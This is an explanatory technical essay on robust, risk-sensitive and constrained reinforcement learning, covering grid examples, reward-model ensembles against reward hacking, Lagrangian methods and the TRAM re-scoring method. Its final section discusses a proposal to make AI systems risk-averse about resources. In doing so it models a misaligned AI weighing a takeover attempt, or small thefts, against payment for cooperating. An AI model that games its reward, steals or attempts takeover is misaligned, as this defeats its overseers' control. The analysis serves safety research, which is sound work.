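In the grid, the short route is worth 17 − 63q, where q is the chance of slipping at P. If q can be anything up to 10%, the worst case is 10%, which makes the short route worth 10.7, so the agent takes the long route, worth 11.87. If q lies between 2% and 8%, the short route is worth at least 11.96, so the agent takes it.

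Often the designer has no clear boundary for the set. In a soft robust process, nature may pick any probabilities but pays for moving away from the model. Suppose a step leads to a good successor worth g or a bad one worth b, and the model gives the bad one probability p. With a KL price, nature is the KL adversary of the entropic risk measure, confined to a single step. It multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by exp(β(g − b)), and the step is worth

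−(1/β) log { (1 − p) exp(−βg) + p exp(−βb) }

On tile P, g = 20, b = −50 and p = 5%. With β = 0.02, nature multiplies the odds of a fall by about 4.1, which raises its probability to 17.6%. The step is then worth 7.69 on average, and adding the KL penalty of 5.20 for changing the probability brings this to 12.89. That makes the short route worth 10.60, so the agent takes the long one. If the two outcomes differed by only 2 points, nature would raise the probability from 5% to 5.2%.

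A risk-averse agent that trusts the 5% figure and a risk-neutral agent that doubts it in this way make the same choice, so an observer could not tell them apart.

### When doubt and risk aversion coincide

Zhang, Hu and Li (2024), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove this equivalence for every convex risk measure. If the penalty on nature's choice of transition probabilities is the penalty function of the risk measure, every policy has the same value in the soft robust process as it has for an agent that applies the risk measure at each step. For a coherent risk measure, the penalty is always zero or infinite, so the soft robust process is an ordinary robust process.

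Their version differs slightly from the usual nested risk measures because it takes a plain average over the agent's random choice of action, so the agent is averse only to randomness in the environment. This lets them define the penalty on nature without reference to the policy. The two versions agree for deterministic policies.

It also makes the search for a policy more reliable. If the agent adjusts a table of action probabilities and every state always has some chance of being visited, following the exact gradient leads to the best policy, whereas with the usual nested risk measures the agent can get stuck at a worse one. The gradient is hard to estimate, however, because it is an average over runs in the worst-case model, and the agent's data come from the real world.

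For the KL penalty, Zhang, Hu and Li therefore use a different algorithm, which learns the average of exp(−βV) from a fixed dataset. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the data needed has an extra factor of (exp(β/(1 − γ))/β)² compared with risk-neutral learning. This factor grows exponentially for large β, like the bound for nested entropic measures. It also grows as β approaches 0, from about 740 at β = 0.1 to 12,000 at β = 0.01 when γ = 0.9, but this growth probably comes from the analysis, since the problem is almost risk-neutral when β is small.

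The equivalence requires nature to choose a model and incur its penalty separately at each state. A set of models that allows this separate choice is called rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that without rectangularity, even calculating the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory, because past moves can reveal which model nature chose.

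Risk measures of the total return usually lead to this harder problem. With CVaR, for example, nature has one budget for the whole run, so what it can do at P depends on how much it has already used. The entropic measure without discounting is an exception, because the KL penalty for a whole run is the sum of the expected penalties for its steps.

Rectangular sets are easier to handle, but they can include combinations of probabilities that no real model allows. Suppose an agent crosses two tiles in the wind. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability p, and the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p, so the expected total is 1 for any p. A rectangular set lets p be chosen separately for each tile. The worst case is then p = 0 at the first tile and p = 1 at the second, so the agent plans for a total of 0.

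### Outcomes the model rules out

If the model gives an outcome zero probability, the KL penalty for nature to make it possible is infinite. The agent that crossed P twenty times without a fall, and estimates probabilities by counting, assigns zero probability to a slip, so its entropic value for the step is exactly 20, however large β is. A tiny positive estimate is little better, because with β = 0.02, nature raises a one-in-a-million chance of a fall only to about four in a million.

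One remedy is to change the model before applying the penalty. If the designer adds one imaginary fall and one imaginary safe crossing to the record, the estimated chance of a slip becomes 1 in 22. The agent with β = 0.02 then takes the long route.

Another remedy is to build the set from the data. Twenty safe crossings in a row would happen 5% of the time if the true chance of a slip were 13.9%, so the designer can include every chance up to that figure in the set. Grand-Clément gives the guarantee as an exercise. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the policy's true average return is no lower than the worst case it was planned for. With this set, the short route is worth only 8.24 in the worst case, so the agent avoids P. After 36 safe crossings, the upper limit would fall below 8.1% and the agent would cross. An entropic agent with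 a fixed β doesn't become less cautious in this way once its estimate has settled.

Both remedies work only for outcomes that someone has thought to list, so a designer who doesn't know about the pit will not add an imaginary fall into it.

### When the set is too wide

A set that is too wide lowers the agent's return. If the true chance of a slip is 1%, the short route averages 16.37, and an agent that prepares for 13.9% loses an average of 4.5 points per run by taking the long route. The loss can persist, because an agent that avoids P never collects the data from crossings that would shrink the set.

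A wide set can lead the agent back to the dangerous route. Suppose the designer knows nothing about slopes and allows a chance of up to 13.9% that any move drops the agent into the pit. The long route takes four moves and has a worst-case value of about −13.8, while the short route takes two and has a value of about 0.15. The agent therefore walks past the pit again, because the set allows the same risk on the safe tiles as on the dangerous one.

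### A penalty on the policy as a change of reward

Nature can also tamper with the reward instead of the transitions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a convex penalty on the policy is equivalent to an adversary of this kind. For a KL penalty with weight c, the adversary may subtract any amounts Δr(a) from the rewards that satisfy, in each state,

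Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δr(a)/c) ≤ 1

Its most harmful choice against a policy π is

Δr(a) = c log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

The average of this change under π is c times the KL divergence, which is exactly the penalty.

For example, Brekelmans and colleagues use two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With c = 1 and a reference policy that takes each action half the time, the optimal policy and the adversary's reply are as follows.

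| Reward | Reference | Optimal policy | Adversary's change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 57.4% | −0.139 | 0.961 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 42.6% | +0.161 | 0.961 |

After the change, both actions are worth the same, so the agent can't gain by shifting towards either. The penalised objective is also 0.961, and the policy is guaranteed at least this much under every change the adversary may make. With c = 0.1, the policy takes the better action 95% of the time and the guarantee rises to 1.036, but the higher guarantee covers a smaller set of changes.

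The guarantee only holds against an adversary that can't lower one reward without raising another and, by Jensen's inequality, can't reduce the reference's average reward. It doesn't cover the typical faulty reward, which overrates one action and is accurate for the rest. If the first action is really worth 0.3, the trained policy earns 0.51, below both the guarantee of 0.961 and the 0.55 that the reference would earn.

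For an arbitrary error, the guarantee falls by c log E_ref[exp(error/c)], which leaves a guarantee of 0.48 here. This bound is another form of the KL inequality for errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the deduction is infinite.

The guarantee also depends on details that don't affect the policy. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, leads to the same policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, since the two differ only by a constant. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the worst-case adversary for the entropy bonus only raises rewards. They use this to explain a puzzling earlier conclusion that stronger regularisation could make a policy less robust. When the reference is included, a stronger penalty protects against more changes to the reward.

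### Several hypotheses about the reward

A designer who suspects particular errors can give the agent several possible rewards. The best-known source of this idea is *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, so it carries little information about anything those environments lacked. In the paper's example, a robot encounters lava, but its designer had thought only of grass and dirt paths. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it are equally consistent with the designer's choice, and a planner that prepares for the worst of them goes around the lava.

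The seedlings on tile B can stand in for the lava. Suppose rain has raised the chance of a slip at P to 10%, so the short route is worth 10.7. The value of the long route depends on which of two equally plausible hypotheses is true. If trampling the seedlings carries no penalty, the route is worth 11.87, and if trampling loses 2 points, it is worth 10.07. An agent that averages the hypotheses values the long route at 10.97, so it takes that route and tramples the seedlings. An agent that assumes the worse hypothesis takes the short route and spares them, as does an agent that subtracts more than a third of the variance between hypotheses from the average. Because these two agents are cautious only about the reward for trampling, they accept a 10% risk of falling into the pit, which the averaging agent avoids.

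Finding the best policy for the worst of several rewards is easier than for the worst of several models. Grand-Clément writes it as a linear program over occupancies:

maximise t
subject to t ≤ Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every hypothesis i

with the usual flow constraints on d. Nature doesn't have to choose separately at each state, because the return is linear in the reward. The gap between the average hypothesis and the worst one is a convex caution penalty, so the best policy may have to randomise, as it did with two danger zones. If the transitions are uncertain too, the problem can become NP-hard again.

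### Combining reward models

In language-model training, the hypotheses are usually an ensemble of separately trained reward models. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the common ways of combining these models' scores from one formula. An adversary reweights the models subject to a KL penalty, so each reply's score is the entropic certainty equivalent of the models' scores. Its extremes are the mean and the lowest score, and it is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

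Their illustration is an ensemble of ten in which eight models like a suspicious reply and two flag it. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it −1, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropic | 0.18 | −0.73 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 0.28 | −1.32 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |

At β = 6 the variance rule gives a score lower than any model's, which no reweighting of the models could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because little about the distribution's shape beyond its spread can be estimated from a few models. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. They also suggest setting β to 1/c, where c is the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, but acknowledge that this is only a convenience because the two numbers serve different purposes.

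According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the lowest-score rule prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. This condition has to hold for every reply the policy might find. The models' scores also need a common zero, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't provide. If one model scores everything 100 points lower than the others, its score is always the lowest and the other models have no influence.

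The same rules work without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on different parts of the data, derives a reward estimate from each, and uses the lowest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty when a system generates N replies and returns the best, subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each reply's score before choosing.

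*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead scales uncertain rewards down. This requires care with negative rewards, because halving the pit's reward from −50 to −25 makes the pit more attractive.

Coste and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that the cautious rules could substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the preference labels were noisy. More recent measurements are harder to interpret. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of KL penalty. They then trained it further on the average score of three small reward models and compared that score with the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up how far the score exceeded accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting level.

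| DPO penalty | Damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a more conservative start makes later reward hacking worse, but the evidence is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The score lagged behind accuracy for most of training, and in one run the gap reached about minus three million, which suggests that the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero. They attribute the effect to a narrower range of replies, but the three models had almost the same entropy when the second stage began. Training also maximised the plain average of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether subtracting the disagreement between them would have helped.

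### Mistakes that every model shares

A penalty on disagreement can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose each of five reward models has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The variance between the models is only 0.1 on average, while the error of their mean has a variance of 0.92. The mean's error is therefore typically about three times as large as the standard deviation between the models. With a hundred models, the variance of the mean's error would still be 0.90.

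The zero-probability limit also applies to a reward ensemble, because the adversary can only reweight the models already in it. If every model scores a bad reply too highly, even an unlimited adversary can't lower the reply's score below the lowest of those scores. Training worsens the problem by moving the policy towards replies that score well and cause little disagreement, which include bad replies that every model overrates.

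Developers often vary the random seed or base model so that an ensemble's members make different errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that this doesn't guarantee different errors on the replies that optimisation finds. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which the lowest-score rule did worse than the plain mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. Disagreement between members may not be a good guide to where more data would help, either. In a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, asking people about the cases on which an ensemble disagreed worked no better than asking about random ones.

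## Choosing the penalty, its weight and the moment to apply it

Every caution penalty has a weight c. A designer can fix c before training, set a limit on the harm and have the training algorithm adjust c to enforce it, or choose c after training.

### Three rules for one pit

Suppose a designer wants at most 2% of runs in the grid to end in the pit. Let x be the share of runs that take the short route. The chance of a fall is f = 0.05x, and the expected return is 11.87 + 1.98x.

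With a fixed penalty of c per fall, the agent's score is 11.87 + (1.98 − 0.05c)x, a straight line in x. The agent always takes the short route if c is below 39.6 and never takes it if c is higher. At exactly 39.6, every mixture has the same score, so no fixed penalty makes the agent settle at 2%.

A hard constraint of f ≤ 2% gives x = 0.4, as before, with a multiplier of 39.6. A log barrier subtracts −c log(0.02 − f) from the return, and setting the slope of the score to zero gives

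f = 0.02 − c/39.6

The agent therefore stays below the limit by c divided by the multiplier, or never takes the short route if that margin exceeds 2%.

Changing the reward affects the rules differently. Raising the reward for reaching G from 20 to 40 increases the short route's advantage from 1.98 to 4.5 points. The returns below exclude the penalties.

| Rule | Goal pays 20: falls, return | Goal pays 40: falls, return |
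|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 per fall | 0%, 11.87 | 5%, 30.95 |
| Limit of 2% | 2%, 12.66 | 2%, 28.25 |
| Barrier at 2%, c = 0.1 | 1.75%, 12.56 | 1.89%, 28.15 |

The fixed penalty stops working once the reward for reaching the goal exceeds about 28. Under the constraint, the multiplier rises from 39.6 to 90 without the designer adjusting it. The barrier works at any positive weight, and a larger reward only shrinks the margin.

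The fixed penalty is still appropriate if a fall really does as much harm as losing 60 points, because the agent should then risk a fall when enough is at stake. A limit suits a harm that the designer can't measure in points. But if the short route were better by only 0.01 points, the constrained agent would still fall in 2% of runs, while the agent with the barrier wouldn't fall at all.

A limit also has to be achievable. If the long route had a 3% chance of a fall, neither route would meet the 2% limit. The multiplier would then rise forever and the barrier would be undefined, while a large enough fixed penalty would still make the agent take the long route. With a barrier, training also has to start from a policy within the limit, because the barrier is undefined on the short route.

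### What happens as c grows

Raising c never increases the risk of the best policy, whatever the penalty. Let A be the best policy at weight c and B the best at a larger weight c′, with expected returns J and risks ρ. Then

J_A − cρ_A ≥ J_B − cρ_B
J_B − c′ρ_B ≥ J_A − c′ρ_A

Adding these gives (c′ − c)(ρ_A − ρ_B) ≥ 0, so B is no riskier than A. The first line then implies that B's return is no higher either. Each c corresponds to one point on a trade-off between return and risk.

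The right penalty weight c depends on the scale of the rewards. Chehade and colleagues tested TRAM, a method for adding caution after training, with c = 5 on a robot arm. In a navigation task, where estimated action values reached about 100,000, they needed weights between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

Too large a weight can make the agent stop moving. Suppose the last step of the long route also had a 1% chance of a fall, which would lower the route's value to 11.36, and that standing still loses 1 point per step, or 10 in total. With a penalty between about 62 and 2,136 per fall, the agent takes the long route, and with a larger one it stands at S forever. A much smaller penalty can have the same effect while the agent is still learning. If it has fallen several times and never reached the goal, its experience gives it no reason to move, and it won't discover the goal's reward if it stops exploring.

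*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds that large weights can destabilise training by forcing abrupt changes to the policy. It recommends lowering the weight when costs are well below the limit, so the agent can explore more.

### Letting training find the weight

The usual way to enforce a limit is to adjust the multiplier λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(f − 0.02))

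Here η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of violating the constraint. λ increases while the agent falls too often and decreases when the agent is safer than necessary.

In the grid, λ never settles. Below 39.6, the agent takes the short route, f is 5%, and λ rises by 0.03η. Above 39.6, the agent takes the long route and λ drops by 0.02η. The agent therefore takes the short route in two rounds out of five, and its average fall rate is exactly 2%. But under each policy, the agent falls in either 5% of runs or none. A designer who keeps only the last policy has about a 40% chance of deploying the one that breaks the limit.

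Entropy bonuses and KL penalties soften these jumps by making the agent's behaviour shift gradually as λ changes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the problem remains if the policy is held fixed while λ adjusts, because the best λ is then zero when the policy is within the limit and as large as possible when it exceeds the limit. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes λ respond continuously. An earlier method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) also adjusts λ in response to the current size of the violation and its trend.

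Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty that can start before the agent reaches the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), this method preserves the constrained optimum, unlike a pure penalty, but the strength of the quadratic penalty often needs careful tuning for each task. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports unstable training or poor trade-offs when the learning rate of the multiplier λ is badly chosen. A designer who uses a constraint therefore doesn't have to choose c, but still has to choose the learning rate of λ.

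Some methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can penalise safe states just because they are near a hazard, and can lose the penalty it had learned for states that are still dangerous.

### A limit on the worst moments

A limit on average cost allows a few very bad moments if the rest are good. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) instead limits a risk measure such as CVaR, applied to a quantity like speed at a random moment of the run. For example, the average speed over the fastest 10% of moments may have to stay below a set maximum.

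This constraint depends only on the occupancy, but the risk is concave in the occupancy, so the policies that satisfy the limit may not form a convex set. Lee and colleagues handle this with the target z from the formula for CVaR. Once z is fixed, the constraint is an ordinary average, which is linear in the occupancy, and a multiplier λ can enforce it if some policy stays strictly below the limit. Their algorithm trains a policy for the current z and λ with a standard method, adjusts both slightly, and repeats.

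This formulation is provably exact if the room-to-spare condition holds throughout a region around the best target. Nobody knows that region in advance, so in practice the search over z is heuristic. The convergence proof guarantees only a nearly stationary point, and every adjustment of z and λ requires an approximately optimal policy.

The experiments tested the method in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using the suite's simplest robot with a little random noise added to its actions. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, trained without a constraint. Cost is the number of time steps with a violation.

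| Task | Cost: PPO | Cost: with limit | Reward: PPO | Reward: with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

With the limit, the agent had no violations in any of the four tasks. It earned only about a tenth of the unconstrained agent's reward in Button, but more than the unconstrained agent in Push. Each result is an average over ten episodes, and an agent with a 10% chance of a violation in each episode would still have a 35% chance of completing ten without one.

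These tasks are also a weak test of CVaR itself. A violation here is either 0 or 1, so if violations occur a share p of the time, the average over the worst tenth of moments is 10p, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting that average to 0.2 is the same as limiting p to 2%, which an ordinary constraint can do. The risk measure matters more in Lee and colleagues' tests with speed limits, where the robot's speed varies continuously. In those tests, z settled at the intended quantile of the speeds, but training took up to 18 million steps and the step sizes needed tuning.

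### Rare harmful replies

Safety training for language models can take the same form, with a learned reward for helpfulness and a limit on a learned cost for harm. If the limit applies to average harm, a model can meet it and still occasionally give a very harmful reply. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to suppress such replies with nested risk measures, either CVaR or the entropic measure, applied at every token.

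The stepwise part comes from the closed form for KL penalties. With reward r, harm cost k, multiplier λ and a total KL weight of c, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref exp((r − λk)/c) = [π_ref exp(r/c)] · exp(−λk/c)

The part in square brackets is the policy that training for helpfulness alone would produce. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first and use that policy as the reference for a second stage that reduces harm.

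Adjusting λ during training works badly here because scores for generated text are noisy. The practical version of the method uses a deliberately large λ in the second stage, then averages the parameters of the helpful network and the safe one. The mixing ratio replaces λ, and developers can choose it after training. But averaging the parameters doesn't average the networks' behaviour, and the result isn't guaranteed to meet the limit.

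The training loss applies the risk measure to the log-ratio between the helpful model's token probabilities and the new model's. With a plain average, this term would be a KL divergence. The risk measure therefore acts directly on how far the new model has drifted from the helpful model, while information about harm comes from people's labels on pairs of replies. Experiments are needed to test whether this suppresses rare harms.

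One experiment used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 safe and unsafe interactions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. The table gives results under injection attacks. Recall is the share of unsafe interactions that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe ones that it does not flag. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. SACPO is an earlier stepwise method without a risk measure.

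| Model | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Stepwise, entropic | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| Stepwise, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

The CVaR version has more than twice SACPO's specificity at nearly the same recall, which is a real improvement. The F1 scores are less impressive, because they imply that about 48% of the interactions were unsafe. A model that flagged every interaction would therefore get an F1 of about 65%, higher than SACPO's. The test also measures how well a model recognises harm, not how rarely it causes harm.

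Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the models' own replies to 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged them. Harmlessness scores varied less with their method than with the alternatives. But if a model gives a terrible reply 1% of the time, there is a 43% chance that none appears in 83 replies, so the test is too small to measure the rare harms that motivate the method.

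### Choosing the penalty after training

TRAM postpones the choice of both the penalty and its weight. It builds directly on the 2020 work on caution, and Amrit Singh Bedi co-wrote both. TRAM first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2026.

The method starts with a library of source policies, each trained on a different task without risk aversion. When a new task and a new hazard appear, it estimates each source's occupancy d_j and its risk ρ(d_j), which can be a log barrier, a KL divergence or any other function of the occupancy. In each state s, it gives every action a the score

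Q_j(s, a) − cρ(d_j)

Q_j(s, a) is the expected return on the new task from taking action a in state s and then following source j. The agent takes the action with the highest score over all sources and repeats the calculation in the next state, so one run can combine parts of several policies without retraining any of them. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, the agent can store each source's expected feature totals and compute Q_j for a new reward with one dot product.

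The main theorem compares the stitched policy with the policy that maximises return alone. After subtracting c times each policy's actual risk, the stitched policy is worse by at most

min over j of C_j + 4Lc

C_j measures how much the new rewards differ from source j's original ones along the relevant paths, and L limits how quickly the risk can change with the occupancy. For return without the risk term, the bound is C_j + 2Lc.

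These bounds grow with c, so they are weakest when the penalty has the most weight. In the grid, a penalty on the share of time in the pit needs a weight of about 49 to make the long route better. For this penalty L is 1/2, so at c = 50 the second bound allows a loss of 50 points of return even if C_j is zero, while an agent that wandered forever would lose only 24.

The theorem also doesn't show that the stitched policy is safe, and Chehade and colleagues say that the method doesn't certify this policy's risk. For example, suppose the only source policy in the grid was trained on a task that gave 2 points for moving from S to A. The source goes up at S and takes the long route, so its exposure to the pit is zero, but it would step right if it were on P. On the original task, going right at S and then following the source is worth 13.85, while going up is worth 11.87. Both scores carry a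 penalty of zero, so TRAM walks past the pit however large c is.

For a convex penalty, the stitched policy's risk is at most an average of the sources' risks plus L times the distance between the stitched policy's occupancy and the same average of the sources' occupancies. That distance is large in this example. The bound relies on convexity, so it doesn't extend to variance.

### How well re-scoring works

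In small grids, TRAM avoided newly marked danger zones that a method based on return variance failed to avoid. It also took the high-reward path when there was no hazard, whereas source policies trained with a variance penalty stayed cautious.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, Chehade and colleagues trained four sources on different goals, then added a new goal and a forbidden region. Over 100 tests, the arm's tip entered the region 85% of the time without the risk term and 26% with it, though the tip ended slightly further from the goal when the term was used. In a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, the risk term reduced the share of episodes in which the robot entered a forbidden circle from 50.2% to 20.9%.

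A separate navigation test with 39 sources included a version of PPO trained for the new goal and hazard. The target was to enter the circle in no more than 10% of episodes.

| Method | Reaches the goal | Enters the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

PPO missed its target but beat the first two TRAM settings on both measures. Chehade and colleagues describe the methods as different points on the trade-off, since the robot entered the circle in fewer than 10% of episodes only with the last TRAM setting. But a robot that ran the PPO policy in 36% of episodes and stood still in the rest would match that setting's rate of about 8.6%, and would reach the goal in 36% of episodes instead of 10%.

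Stitching can work better than picking one source for the whole episode. With a smaller circle and a log-barrier penalty, the stitched policy reached the goal 72% of the time and entered the circle 22% of the time. The closest single source reached the goal 46% of the time and entered the circle 29% of the time. But a larger c doesn't always make the stitched policy safer, although it would for an exact optimum. With the largest circle, increasing c from 128,000 to 256,000 raised the rate of entry from 45% to 55%.

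The language-model test combined two fixed 7-billion-parameter models. At every token, TRAM weighed a reward model's estimate against the KL divergence from a safe reference model. Without the KL term, the combination got the highest reward-model score, but GPT-4 rated TRAM's replies better in most comparisons. This matches the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The theorem doesn't cover this test because the penalty is on divergence between token probabilities, not occupancies.

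### Training or deployment

The case for waiting is strongest when the hazard isn't known during training, because an agent that learned to avoid one hazard may have lost the behaviour it needs to avoid another. Chehade and colleagues prove that a risk-neutral library is at least as good a starting point as the cautious libraries for an unknown future penalty, provided that mixtures of its occupancies include everything available from the cautious ones. Risk-neutral training doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. If the library for the grid contained only the ordinary risk-neutral policy, TRAM would subtract the same penalty from every action and take the short route at any c.

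Waiting also saves computing time, though less than it seems. Training PPO for the new hazard took about 40 minutes. TRAM trained nothing, but it had to estimate each source's risk from simulated runs. With 200 runs for each of the 39 sources, that would take about two hours on one processor, or three minutes if all the sources ran in parallel. The saving would be much larger for a language model, because retraining one takes a lot of computation.

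Caution added at deployment can't prevent accidents during training, which matters for a robot that learns in the real world. It also can't supply a safe behaviour that no source has learned. When a designer knows the hazard in advance and it won't change, training with a constraint is better, and the PPO results support this even though the PPO agent missed its target. Re-scoring is more useful for hazards that appear later. Before relying on it, a designer should run the stitched policy in a simulator and measure its exposure directly.

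## Training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources

All the penalties so far change the score that training maximises. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought in June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose changing the trained system's preferences. They argue that developers should train AI systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value, as a failsafe in case a system is misaligned, meaning it ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system might gain a great deal by escaping human control, but a sufficiently risk-averse one would prefer a small, reliable wage.

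### What it costs to outbid a rebellion

Suppose a misaligned system estimates that a takeover attempt would gain it resources worth W dollars with probability s and otherwise leave it with nothing. Its developers offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it estimates that they will pay with probability p. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate only if x exceeds (s/p)W. With s = 50% and p = 51%, the developers would have to promise it more than 98% of what it could seize.

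Thornley and MacAskill suggest aiming instead for a system whose utility from wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

This rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble, so exp(−α CE) = E[exp(−αw)] and

CE = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αw)]

This is the certainty equivalent of the entropic risk measure, with α in place of β. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) gives the example of a coin toss for $100 or nothing, with α = 0.01 per dollar. The toss is worth about $38 to the system, so the system prefers a sure $40 to the toss but prefers the toss to a sure $5.

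The entropic measure is cash-invariant and additive over independent returns, so neither the system's savings nor any independent income changes how it ranks its options. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The system doesn't take more risk as it gets richer, and a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing what the system thinks it owns. A system that refuses one gamble also refuses a thousand independent copies of it. This was a drawback for a firm with ten thousand robots, but here it stops the system from reasoning that many copies of itself could all take the gamble and average out the risk.

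A successful takeover has a utility of almost exactly 1, however large W is. The system therefore cooperates if p(1 − exp(−αx)) > s, which gives

x > (1/α) log(p/(p − s))

With p = 51%, s = 50% and α = 0.01, this is 100 × log 51 ≈ $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the system discounts future money at 10% a year, that offer is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. With α = 0.000001, the offer has to be 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million or $1,000 a day. A system with this lower α is close to risk-neutral about everyday sums, since it is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a coin toss that pays $2,001 or nothing.

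| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Believed chance of payment | Offer needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 50% | 50% | No offer is enough |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough |

Cooperating can never be worth more than p, so the argument only works if the system thinks payment is likelier than a successful takeover. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum in case developers misjudge the system. Paying more can make up for a badly estimated α, but no amount is enough if the system thinks it is less likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover. They therefore also want developers to build a record of paying, make public commitments, and reserve some communication channels for genuine offers.

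### Too much caution

A higher α makes takeover less attractive but small, safe thefts more attractive. Suppose the system can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01, cooperation has a utility of 0.50 and theft 0.09, so the system cooperates. At α = 0.1, cooperation has a utility of 0.51 and theft 0.63, so it steals. The system switches to stealing at α ≈ 0.072. Above that, a larger payment for cooperating doesn't help because the utility of cooperation is already close to its maximum of 0.51.

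Even at α = 0.01, the system would choose to steal any amount above about $70 if it had a 99% chance of getting away with it. Developers can prevent this by making their payments more certain. If the system were 99% sure of receiving its $394, it would have no reason to attempt a $70 theft with the same chance of success.

### A want, and not a penalty

An agent trained to be cautious about its return isn't necessarily cautious about money it controls, so *Risk Averse AIs*, the forum version of the proposal, distinguishes the two. Conversely, a risk-neutral training objective can reward choices that are risk-averse about money.

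Thornley and MacAskill describe a method of this kind, payment-augmented reinforcement learning. Developers leave the reward unchanged but pay the system real money according to its reward, and let it see the payments. They set each payment so that the gain in utility is proportional to the discounted reward. For example, if a run ends with a single reward G between 0 and 1 and the system has no savings, the payment could be

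−100 log(1 − 0.9G)

This payment rule pays about $60 for a reward of 0.5 and $230 for a reward of 1. A sure reward of 0.5 has the same average as an even chance of 0 or 1, and a system with risk aversion α = 0.01 is likewise indifferent between a sure $60 and an even chance of $230 or nothing. The policy with the highest average reward is therefore also the best policy for such a system.

The proof shows that the two aims agree during training, but not that the system will acquire the second one. A system that ignored the money and cared only about reward would behave identically. The method also can't teach a system about risk when only two results are possible, such as a right or a wrong answer, because the system should then maximise the chance of the better result whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the system bet on its own success in such tasks.

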